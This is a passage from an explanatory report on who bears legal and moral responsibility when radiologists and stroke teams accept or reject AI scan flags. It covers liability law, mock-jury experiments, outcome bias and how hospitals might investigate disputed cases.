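A hospital would not be negligent merely because its AI tool sometimes errs. Berz compares this with *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a passer-by outside the ground. The risk was foreseeable but so small that the club did not have to stop play. If a system does much more good than harm and the hospital has taken sensible precautions, a court may likewise find no negligence even though some patients are harmed.

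A patient could answer with evidence that the same failure kept happening. In Stockholm, most of Tool A's false marks were on normal brain structures. A hospital that saw this pattern in its own scans and did not warn its staff would have trouble arguing that the next such error was an unavoidable accident. Berz adds that if a hospital knows a system performs worse for a particular group of patients, doctors may have to tell those patients before relying on it.

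According to the AMA (American Medical Association), which opposed the proposal, a final US federal rule also requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. An unequal rate of disagreements, like the one at Northwell, might be a reason to investigate.

In most US states, the provider still bears the liability. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, describing a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI companies over who should be responsible for AI agents that act more independently. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance, which Anderson sees as a possible sign of change.

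### Claims against the manufacturer

Under product liability law, a patient can recover compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence but must prove that the product was defective. Lawton and colleagues point out that the relevant statute in England dates from 1987 and apparently does not cover software supplied without hardware. Under the statute, courts also assess a product as it was when supplied, which leaves out later updates, and manufacturers can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

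Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, expects American patients to have trouble getting information about how a product works and proposing a reasonable alternative design. The hospital and the manufacturer may also blame each other, or may have agreed by contract who will pay.

Comparing products could help a patient show that a better alternative design was possible. Tool B rarely made Tool A's mistake on the same Stockholm scans, so a patient harmed by Tool A could cite Tool B as evidence. Aidoc's occasional false flags would be much weaker evidence of a defect, because every detector of this kind raises some false alarms.

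A licensing agreement can also protect a developer. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Of the cases cited by Berz or Bettelheim, this is the closest to the stroke case, but it concerned the developer's responsibility rather than a doctor's decision to accept or reject a conflicting output. Neither source names a decided or pending case whose outcome depends on such a conflict.

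The Alabama result would be troubling if many other courts followed it. Nearly every scan detector leaves the final decision to a doctor, so the same clause could protect nearly every developer, however badly its detector worked.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes claims against manufacturers easier. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and takes account of updates and of a system's ability to keep learning. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove.

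Detectors in use before that date generally stay under the old rules, so for some years two patients harmed by similar software may have different rights. The Directive does not change the law in England. Under the Directive, patients must still show a defect, and a patient harmed by one of the few wrong answers from a good detector may still have no claim against anybody.

### Time-critical software and the FDA

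In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The agency revised its interpretation of the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). The law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the exemption does not cover software intended to analyse a medical image. Software that detects bleeding on scans is therefore a regulated device, however urgent the decision is.

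Urgency matters more for software that works from ordinary records, such as a language model that suggests a treatment from a patient's notes. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the wording under which software for time-critical decisions automatically lost the exemption. At least one such passage remained, possibly by oversight. Another article in the same publication still advises companies to expect regulation if their software issues time-critical directives. Chen (2026) reports in a guide for device makers that a revised version replaced the 6 January text on 29 January, so the wording may have changed again.

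Regulators have good reason to treat software used in urgent care more strictly. The exemption is partly meant for software whose reasoning a clinician can evaluate, but a doctor who has two minutes may be unable to evaluate even a clear explanation. The same program could therefore be safe in an outpatient clinic and risky in an ambulance. If such a program is not regulated, the hospital may be the only organisation that tests it before a patient depends on it.

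### Overrides, logs and missing records

The EU's AI Act will require more of hospitals that use high-risk AI systems, which include most AI medical devices. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and those people must be able to override the system and stay alert to automation bias. Hospitals will also have to monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

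According to Berz, most of the Act begins to apply on 2 August 2026. The original timetable gave AI in medical devices until 2 August 2027, and a European Commission proposal of November 2025 would extend this to 2 August 2028. Under either timetable, these duties do not yet bind a hospital that treats a stroke patient in December 2026.

Six months is also short for a negligence case, since a patient in England usually has three years to start a claim. A relative may not learn that an AI tool was involved until long after the hospital could lawfully have deleted the log. A hospital that wants to defend its staff should keep the log for longer.

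A court can hold missing records against whoever had a duty to keep them. Berz contrasts two English cases. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments, so the court treated the claimant's evidence more favourably and the employer's more sceptically. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a call log was missing, but nobody had a duty to preserve it, and the court refused to draw the conclusion the claimant wanted.

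Berz concludes that it matters whether the records are missing because somebody breached a duty, and whether that duty was meant to protect against that kind of gap. The burden of proof stays with the patient, but the court may fill the gap in the patient's favour. In Berz's view, defendants who controlled the missing information should not benefit in court from its absence.

In the stroke case, the most useful record might be the one showing whether the radiologist opened the flag before clearing the scan. If the hospital had a duty to keep that record and deleted it, a court could infer that nobody had opened the flag. That would help to show that the decision was unreasonable, but not that there was a bleed or that the drug caused the harm, because the record would not have contained evidence of either.

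Germany has a stricter rule for patient files. If a doctor should have recorded an essential measure but did not, the court presumes that the doctor did not take it. A radiologist who examined the flag, judged it to be a vein and wrote nothing down could have to prove that the examination took place. Berz wants clinicians to record how they weighed the AI's output as well as what they decided. In an emergency, the note has to be quick to write, perhaps one line giving the reason for rejecting the flag and the time of any call to a colleague.

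A patient can't prove negligence just by showing that the AI system gave a wrong answer. English courts sometimes infer negligence when an accident would not ordinarily happen without carelessness, but Berz doubts that they will often do so in AI cases, because even well-tested systems produce false positives and false negatives. Several organisations may also share control of the system, which makes it harder to tell who was careless.

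### The American Medical Association's proposal

In November 2026, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. According to Bettelheim, the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. It wants organisations that require physicians to use a particular product to be responsible for the harmful errors that result.

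The proposal followed an AMA issue brief. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. Bruce (2026) adds in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that it targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make one party pay for another's liability. The principle is that whoever can best understand and reduce a risk should be responsible for it. In an earlier statement on national AI policy, the AMA said that worries about liability also make physicians hesitate to adopt AI.

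That principle is sensible. Under it, the manufacturer would be responsible for Tool A's trouble with normal veins, and the hospital for a badly chosen alert setting. It gives less support to a general protection from liability for physicians. A radiologist is often best placed to notice that a particular flag is false, and by the AMA's own reasoning should be held responsible for not looking.

A shield could also leave patients with nobody to sue. The AMA would have them sue the manufacturer, but product claims are difficult and, as in Alabama, a licence may shift responsibility back to the doctor. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each group can reasonably object to bearing the whole cost, but if the law exempted them all, patients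 would bear it.

The wording of any liability shield would affect how doctors handle disagreements with AI. If "using the product as intended" meant following its output, the law would protect a doctor who deferred to a false flag but not one who overrode a correct flag after a careful look. Doctors who already feel legally exposed when they contradict AI would have another reason to defer to it. A law could avoid this by protecting anyone who examined the output and followed the hospital's procedure for disagreements, whichever answer they then acted on.

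Other proposals would compensate patients without first settling who was at fault. Lawton and colleagues discuss insurance schemes in which clinicians and developers pool the risk, and Berz suggests that no-fault compensation might suit areas where nobody can trace the cause of an error. Such a scheme could pay a patient who was harmed by a reasonable decision and an ordinary false alarm, and who would get nothing under negligence law. Someone would still have to decide whether the AI-related decision caused the harm, which can rarely be proved for a stroke patient who went without the drug.

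## How do jurors, doctors and reviewers assign blame?

Researchers have studied how laypeople, who sit on US juries, and doctors, who advise German judges, react to a clinician who contradicts an AI system. The researchers write a short fictional case in which a patient comes to harm, then give different people versions that vary only in what the AI or the clinician did.

### A missed bleed, with and without a flag

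In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* that is one of the closest matches to the stroke case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that two groups of US adults, 652 and 682 people, acted as jurors. One group read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and the other about one who had missed lung cancer.

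Each juror read one of five versions, chosen at random. The radiologist worked without AI, with an AI system that also missed the abnormality, or with one that flagged it. Some versions also gave the AI's error rate. The jurors then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
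| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned that 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and jurors learned that 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI correctly flagged the bleed, it raised the share of participants siding with the patient by almost 17 percentage points compared with no AI. When the AI missed the bleed too, the share was about 6 points lower than with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people often think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

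The effect on a whole jury could be larger than 17 points. Twelve people drawn at random from the no-AI group would start with a majority for the patient about 56% of the time, compared with 92% for twelve from the group that read about the correct flag. Real jurors hear both sides' experts and then argue with each other, so some of those majorities would not last.

### What a flag should change

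The mock jurors already knew that the bleed was real, so they learned nothing from the flag about whether the radiologist's answer was wrong. The flag could still matter to a fair judgement, both as evidence of how visible the bleed was and as a warning that the radiologist had at the time.

Suppose that half of the bleeds radiologists miss are plain, meaning a competent colleague would have seen them, and half are faint, and that the tool flags 95% of the plain ones and 45% of the faint ones. It then flags 70% of all missed bleeds, as in the earlier example with overlapping errors, though the split is invented. If the tool flagged the bleed, the chance that it was plain rises from 50% to 68%. If the tool missed it too, the chance drops to 8%, because the tool rarely misses plain bleeds.

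Based on visibility alone, jurors should therefore react more strongly when the AI misses the bleed than when it flags it, but the mock jurors reacted more strongly to the flag. Part of that reaction may have been fair, because a warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again that a radiologist without AI doesn't have. But the AI's miss should have helped the defence more than it did, at least if the tool was good.

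In the bleed case, telling jurors that half of the AI's positive results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%, slightly below the share with no AI. The drop makes some sense because an unreliable flag is easier to doubt, but a 50% chance of a bleed is still five times the 10% action threshold in the earlier example. A radiologist who believed that figure should have checked very carefully before anyone gave a clot-dissolving drug.

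The 50% also doesn't measure what matters in a dispute, which is how often the tool is right when it contradicts the radiologist. The tool in the worked example has almost the same false discovery rate, 49%, yet it was right in only 9.7% of such disagreements. A defence lawyer would do better to present the 9.7% figure, though the patient's lawyer could reply that even that chance justified calling a second reader.

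Jurors could also misread the 1% false omission rate as meaning that the tool is nearly perfect and that any bleed it missed must have been almost invisible. If 4.5% of patients have a bleed, as in Stockholm, a tool can miss about a fifth of all bleeds and still have a false omission rate of 1%. A jury could learn more about how hard the bleed was to see from the tool's sensitivity.

Both error rates helped the radiologist, although one makes the AI look reliable and the other makes it look unreliable. Bernstein and colleagues think that reminding people that AI is imperfect may make them more forgiving of human oversights. The jurors could also have reasoned that a scan was probably difficult to read if a reliable tool missed something on it, and that an unreliable tool's flag deserves little weight. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

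In the cancer case, the same information about false alarms lowered the share of jurors siding with the patient only from 78.7% to 73.1%. The researchers suggest that jurors may have seen the two diseases or their outcomes differently. A radiologist therefore can't count on persuading every jury with error rates.

### One reading or two

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Bernstein, Baird and three colleagues, *Nature Health*, March 2026) tested another change. Its invented case is nearly identical to the stroke case. A 50-year-old came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and had a CT scan. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received alteplase and suffered irreversible brain damage.

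Of the 282 participants, 142 judged a case in which the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The other 140 judged a case in which the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with the flag. In the first group, 106 people (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 (52.9%) in the second. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist who used no AI.

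All the participants had read that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge ordinary for their profession. Reading a scan twice looks more careful, but the radiologist who did so missed the bleed both times.

The two versions differ both in the number of readings and in whether the radiologist formed a view before seeing the flag. The researchers acknowledge that the independent view may be what mattered. To find out, they would need a version in which the radiologist reads the scan twice with the flag visible both times.

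Reading the scan before seeing the AI's output is a sensible protection against automation bias, but the radiologist made the opposite error by rejecting a correct flag. In the experiment with injured children, clinicians who had already chosen a wrong answer rarely changed it after a correct recommendation. A hospital that makes radiologists commit to an answer first might therefore get more sympathy from juries but miss more of the bleeds that the AI finds, so it would have to measure both effects.

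### Accepting and rejecting treatment advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked US adults to judge a physician's response to treatment advice from an AI system. In the hypothetical case, the system recommended a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or five times that amount. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the woman was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

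*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The researchers asked the laypeople to imagine being jurors and the physicians to imagine being medical experts in the case. The table shows their average ratings, where a higher number means they judged the decision more reasonable.

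| AI's advice and physician's decision | US adults, Tobia and colleagues | US adults, Tacconelli and colleagues | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(For the German physicians, the article prints 60.07 instead of 6.07, an obvious misprint.)

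All the groups thought it less reasonable to reject the standard dose than to accept it. When the AI recommended the high dose, Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting the advice. Legal scholars had expected physicians to face greater legal risk if they followed AI advice to depart from standard care. These ratings suggest that the AI's support offsets much of that risk.

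A physician who rejected the standard dose both contradicted the AI and departed from normal practice, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contradicting the AI. Holding the treatment constant is more informative. Tacconelli and colleagues' US participants gave the high dose 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the AI had advised against it. They gave the standard dose 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 without it. Both doses scored 0.42 points higher with the AI's support.

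The same comparison gives 1.22 points in Tobia and colleagues' data from March 2020. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as a successful replication. The general pattern was the same, but the AI's influence on American ratings was only about a third as large as in the 2020 data. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in some other way.

The claim that people judged accepting and rejecting unusual advice alike is also better supported for some groups than for others. The researchers' test counts two judgements as equivalent if they differ by less than half a standard deviation. For the US adults, that is about 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting the standard dose. This wide margin hardly matters for their judgements of the high dose, where the gap was only 0.13 points. For the German physicians,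 the high-dose gap was 0.28 points, and the true gap could plausibly be almost 0.7 in favour of accepting.

The physicians were more lenient than the US adults, with ratings 0.67 points higher on average. That should reassure a doctor facing a court-appointed expert, although these physicians worked at academic hospitals and may have had less forensic experience than such experts. The physicians still gave the lowest rating to the colleague who rejected the AI's standard advice.

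### Following the computer as a defence

Tobia and colleagues point out that the AI's advice was wrong for the patient when physicians accepted it and correct when they rejected it. Participants therefore judged physicians who mistakenly deferred to the AI less harshly than those who mistakenly overrode it.

Studies of older diagnostic software also suggest that doctors are safer from blame when they side with the computer. Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, asked 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates about doctors whose patients had bad outcomes. Participants assigned less fault to a doctor who followed a computer aid against the doctor's own opinion than to one who had no aid. They assigned about as much fault to a doctor who defied the aid as to one who had none. In the bleed experiment, by contrast, the AI increased blame for the radiologist who contradicted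 it and gave little protection to the one who agreed.

A more realistic mock trial produced a weaker effect. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, sent a filmed malpractice trial to adults eligible for jury service. The physician had to decide whether to operate for possible appendicitis, with or without a scoring system based on the patient's symptoms. Using the aid made no difference to whether jurors thought the physician had met the standard of care. Among jurors who thought the physician had fallen short of it, those who had watched a physician defy the aid wanted a harsher punishment.

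*Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), the researchers' earlier conference report, instead found that its 655 jurors were more likely to blame a physician who used the aid, got a high score and then ignored it. The later journal article probably deserves more weight, but the disagreement suggests that the effect on verdicts depends on how the researchers analysed it. Both reports found the harsher punishment. A paper scoring system may also impress jurors less than modern AI does.

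### Blaming the hospital

The public blames hospitals more for a harmful event when AI was involved. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 299 people, mostly in the UK, how responsible a hospital was for such an event. The average rating was 5.80 when AI had acted alone, 5.10 when a physician and AI had worked together, and 4.67 when a physician had acted alone. People were also most willing to complain or take legal action when AI had acted alone.

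Cambridge Judge Business School describes a second experiment, with 602 people, that compared three ways for physicians and AI to work together. In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main task with limited oversight. In sequential collaboration, a physician reviews the AI's output. In interactive collaboration, the physician combines the AI's output with an independent assessment. Participants' ratings of the hospital's responsibility averaged 5.68 for autonomous, 5.38 for sequential and 4.87 for interactive collaboration, compared with 4.82 for a physician alone. Interactive collaboration also made participants less inclined to complain than AI alone did. Their willingness to sue fell by less, and that drop could be due to chance.

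This fits the experiment on reading scans twice, since both laypeople and mock jurors were more forgiving when the clinician had made an independent assessment. The Cambridge article suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That is good advice if the hospital really works that way, but a hospital could also use it to reduce complaints by changing only its leaflets.

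People who blame the hospital more do not necessarily blame the doctor less. Choi and colleagues measured reactions to the hospital, so their results can't show whether participants shifted blame away from the physician or increased the total blame. If a radiologist ignores a correct AI flag, a jury might judge the radiologist more harshly and the public might also judge the hospital more harshly.

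### Judging a decision after the harm

In all the malpractice experiments described here, participants knew that the patient had come to harm. That is realistic, because patients rarely sue when nothing has gone wrong. But it means that everyone who judged the clinician knew how the case had turned out, which the clinician did not know when making the decision.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) explains that people don't realise how much learning about the event has changed their view. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Participants read about historical situations, and being told an outcome, even a false one, made it seem more likely and changed which details they thought relevant.

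Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. But the evidence for hindsight bias does not depend on Fischhoff's paper alone. *Hindsight bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject, including work on medical diagnosis.

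Outcome bias is judging a decision as worse because it turned out badly. It can occur even when people know exactly how risky the decision was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave participants all the relevant information the decision-maker had, along with the result. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), 692 people judged one of Baron and Hershey's cases, in which a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a heart operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Participants rated the decision to operate as better if the operation had succeeded.

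The difference was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It was larger than in the original experiment, where 20 students had seen the same decisions with both good and bad results and some remembered their earlier ratings. Even people who said the outcome should not count showed the bias, so a judge's instruction to ignore the result may have little effect on a jury.

Doctors also judge care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed the patient. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent, or the reverse. Making the injury permanent lowered the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and making it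 temporary raised the share by 28 points. An expert who knows that the stroke patient died may therefore be harder on the radiologist than one who thinks the patient recovered.

### What a saved flag adds

Hindsight is a particular problem with scans because people can look at the image again later. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that even lay jurors may be able to see an abnormality once someone has pointed it out. They then find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it.

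*Radiologist burnout* mentions that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images. In the stroke case, a juror could then see a scan on which the AI had marked the bleed before the patient got the drug. That might strengthen hindsight bias by making the bleed seem obvious, and outcome bias by making it easy to imagine the team withholding the drug and the patient going home.

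The jury also wouldn't see the other disputed flags, only one where the tool was right and the radiologist appeared to ignore it. In the worked example, a radiologist who rejected every disputed flag would be right nine times in ten, but only a patient who had a bleed could sue over a missed one.

These effects are plausible, but the AI experiments did not test them. To do so, researchers would need versions in which the patient comes to no harm, so they could check whether a flag makes people more sensitive to the outcome. They would also need versions with a false flag. The AI's flag was always correct in the bleed and cancer experiments, so the results can't show how a jury would treat a team that followed a false alarm and left a patient disabled.

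A saved record can also help the radiologist. If it includes the tool's other flags from that shift, a reviewer can see how many were false. If it shows when and for how long the radiologist viewed the marked image, the reviewer can judge the radiologist's conduct without guessing from the result.

### Defensive testing

Defensive medicine means ordering tests or choosing treatments mainly to avoid blame. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients would then have unnecessary scans and tests, which bring anxiety and expense.

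Extra checking is sometimes worthwhile. If fear of a lawsuit makes a radiologist call a second reader about a disputed bleed, the patient probably benefits, as the earlier calculations showed. In that example, an extra reading for every disputed flag would mean about ten readings for each real bleed. In the Dutch chest X-ray study, by contrast, a follow-up test for each of the 5,289 possible omissions would have meant about 150 tests for each clinically relevant finding that the hospitals confirmed.

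The most harmful defensive choice in the stroke case would be to withhold the drug whenever the tool raises a flag. A team that did this would avoid the kind of lawsuit used in the mock jury experiments, and the patients it left disabled could rarely prove that the drug would have helped them. Neither experiment on missed bleeds included such a patient, so stroke teams reading the results learn only about the legal risk of giving the drug.

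Hospitals would probably be making a mistake if they avoided AI because mock jurors were easier on a radiologist who had none. The experiments measure blame for each missed bleed, and a good tool should reduce the number of misses. Tobia and colleagues likewise distinguish the chance of liability after harm from the chance of harm itself.

Suppose that every missed bleed leads to a trial, and that the radiologist's chance of losing equals the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient. In the worked example, a radiologist without AI misses 100 bleeds and loses about 56 cases. A radiologist who uses the tool and accepts 80 of its 95 correct disputed flags misses 20 bleeds, 15 that the tool flagged and 5 that it missed. That radiologist loses about 13 cases, even though jurors side with the patient more often when the tool flagged the bleed. The tool would increase the number of lost cases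 only if the radiologist rejected at least 74 of the 95 correct flags.

In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein also advised hospitals to choose the alert threshold carefully, especially when AI sorts scans for a rare condition, as in breast cancer screening. A lower threshold produces more false flags, and each one gives a worried radiologist another reason to order a test.

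## How should a hospital investigate such a case?

Jurors who know that a patient died and can see the AI's mark on the scan are badly placed to judge the radiologist fairly. A hospital can judge more fairly because it can choose what its reviewers see and in what order. It can also examine the software settings and staffing, which a claim against one doctor may never cover.

### AI morbidity and mortality reviews

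At morbidity and mortality conferences, surgeons review complications and deaths to learn from them. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for errors and near misses involving AI. A standing group would include clinicians and experts in hospital software, patient safety and operations, with pharmacists or other specialists joining as needed. The group would be independent of the AI's developers and vendors, report to the hospital's patient safety committee, and have the authority to assign corrective actions.

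Clinicians who report a case fill in a short form covering the tool, its input and output, what a safe output would have been, and the actual or possible harm. Investigators then try to find out what clinicians usually can't know, such as the software version, the settings, and whether the hospital had approved the tool for that use. If the logs are missing, investigators continue the review and treat the gap as a possible weakness in the hospital's controls.

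The group then traces the risk from the patient's data through the AI's output, its display on screen, the clinician's interpretation and the action that followed. In one example, an AI system recommends an antibiotic for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin without accounting for the bleeding the combination can cause. The trigger is the choice of an antibiotic for someone on warfarin, the mechanism is the missed interaction, and the effect on care is a dangerous recommendation. The corrective actions include an automatic interaction check and a pharmacist's review.

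Mui and colleagues want the process to be "blame-free but not accountability-free". Each review has to end with a corrective action, a person responsible for it and a timeline, but the group does not look for someone to punish. That should make staff more willing to report their own mistakes. This approach is harder to apply to a radiologist who keeps closing alerts unread after several reminders, so a hospital should decide beforehand when a case goes to a separate disciplinary process.

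There is little evidence so far that the reviews work, and nobody has yet tested whether they prevent later errors. Two of the proposal's authors classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. All five cases concerned medication in outpatient care, and none involved a scan, an emergency or a clinician who disagreed with the AI.

The form also fits disagreements poorly. Its fields for the "observed failure" and the "expected safe output" apply only if the AI was wrong, and at the start of the stroke review, nobody knows whether it was. The form has no field for what the clinician thought before seeing the output. A hospital could keep the meeting but would need to do the work in a different order for disputed cases.

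### Rebuilding the timeline

Take the version of the stroke case in which the team gives the drug despite the flag and the patient bleeds severely. Investigators can start by collecting times from the scanner, the AI software, the reporting system, the phone log and the drug chart. Suppose they find this:

| Minutes after the scan | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | The tool flags a bleed |
| 5 | The radiologist opens the scan |
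| 8 | The radiologist closes the alert without opening the marked image |
| 9 | The radiologist signs a report of no bleeding |
| 16 | The stroke team gives the drug |
| 180 | The patient gets worse, and a new scan shows a large bleed |

A second radiologist was on call, but nobody phoned.

Investigators also need to know what information each side had. The tool had only the images. The radiologist knew the patient's symptoms and knew that the tool had flagged something, but not where. The stroke team may have seen only the signed report, in which case the team did not override anything. *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients* notes that relatives may add perspectives missing from staff accounts and medical records. After a stroke, a relative may be the only person who knows when the symptoms began.

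The estimate of who was right depends on whether the radiologist looked at the AI's mark. Because the radiologist read the scan without looking at it, the disputed flag had a 9.7% chance of being correct, which rose to 62% once the patient bled. If the radiologist had examined the mark and rejected it, the chance would have started at 1.7%, under the earlier assumptions about how well radiologists check flags, and risen to only about 21%.

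### Rereading the scan

Reviewers should determine whether there was a bleed and whether a competent colleague would have seen it. For the first question, they should eventually look at everything, including later scans. For the second, they should see only what was available to the radiologist at the time. They should do this blind reading first, because a reviewer can't forget a mark on the scan after seeing it.

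Knowing that another test was positive can make people search harder for disease, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls diagnostic review bias. The radiologist had a positive flag too, but a reading without it shows how visible the bleed was on its own. Even the request for a review could make readers suspicious, so the hospital can hide the scan among, say, 20 ordinary ones, each with its original request form.

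Such reviews are practical. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* describes how 30 radiologists checked head scans for Medica, a British company that reads scans remotely. They looked at the original images before seeing the report and the AI's marked image, and nobody audited their own reports. One auditor read each scan, which may be enough for routine checks but doesn't show how many colleagues would have missed a bleed. Even with three readers, if half of all competent radiologists would miss a bleed, there is a one in eight chance that all three would find it and the hospital would wrongly conclude that it was easy to see.

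Suppose five blinded colleagues read the stroke scan and three report a small bleed, and the later scan shows that the large bleed began in the same spot. The tool was then right and the radiologist was wrong. But two of the five colleagues also missed the bleed, so the miss alone is weak evidence that the radiologist read the scan carelessly.

### Judging the decisions

The reviewers still have to judge how the radiologist responded to the alert. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI systems, offers a method they can use. It rates each decision on the evidence available when the system made it. Three people with clinical backgrounds score each decision independently, and senior physicians settle the larger disagreements. The audit also compares decisions with the patient's final diagnosis, which a hospital's reviewers should not know at this stage. The hospital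 could show them the case step by step, pausing at minute 8 to ask what they would do next.

The hospital could also test its reviewers for outcome bias. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave groups of doctors a case with one of three endings: suicide, homicide or no harm. The hospital could give half its reviewers a version in which the stroke patient goes home well. If those reviewers are much more lenient, the outcome is influencing their judgment.

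The patient was well inside the treatment window and a second reader was available. In the earlier calculations, a ten-minute call was the better choice across a wide range of assumptions about how dangerous it is to treat a patient with a bleed. Giving the drug at a 9.7% risk might have been defensible if nobody had been available to ask. Closing the alert without looking and failing to call were both unreasonable. The stroke team acted reasonably if it saw only a clean report.

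The reviewers should next ask whether the radiologist's decisions caused the harm. Given that there was a bleed, the chance that the drug caused the severe bleeding is 50%, using the earlier invented figures. So even if opening the marked image would certainly have changed the report, the patient might well have bled severely anyway. If a second reader would have found the bleed as often as the five reviewers did, a phone call would have prevented the harm in about 30% of such cases. The hospital can tell the family that two of the radiologist's decisions were unreasonable, but not that better decisions would have saved the patient.

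### Looking upstream

Investigators should then ask why the radiologist closed the alert. The alert setting may have produced too many false alarms, or several other urgent scans may have been waiting. Perhaps nobody had told the night staff what an alert meant. A recent software update could also have changed how the tool behaves. *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* lists system configuration, upgrades and patches among the sources of incidents that researchers have studied. *Patient misidentification and data integrity risks in ultrasound imaging* uses an 18-step workflow model to trace where the failure in an imaging incident began, how it spread and where it became apparent.

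Staff at the bedside can't see some faults in an AI system. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) logged the output of a warning system in an intensive care unit in Bern. The predicted risk fell from 0.18 when a patient's last blood test was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The software had apparently learned that doctors order more tests when they are worried. A doctor who saw the score falling could reasonably have felt reassured, and an inquiry into why that doctor trusted the score would have missed the fault in the software.

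Past disagreements can show whether the case is part of a pattern. Suppose blinded readers review 100 earlier disputed flags and find ten real bleeds. The true share of disputed flags that are correct is then probably between 5% and 18%, which is precise enough to show that these flags are usually wrong but still worth checking. Investigators should also count how often radiologists close alerts without opening them. If most radiologists do, this one was following a local habit that the hospital had allowed to develop.

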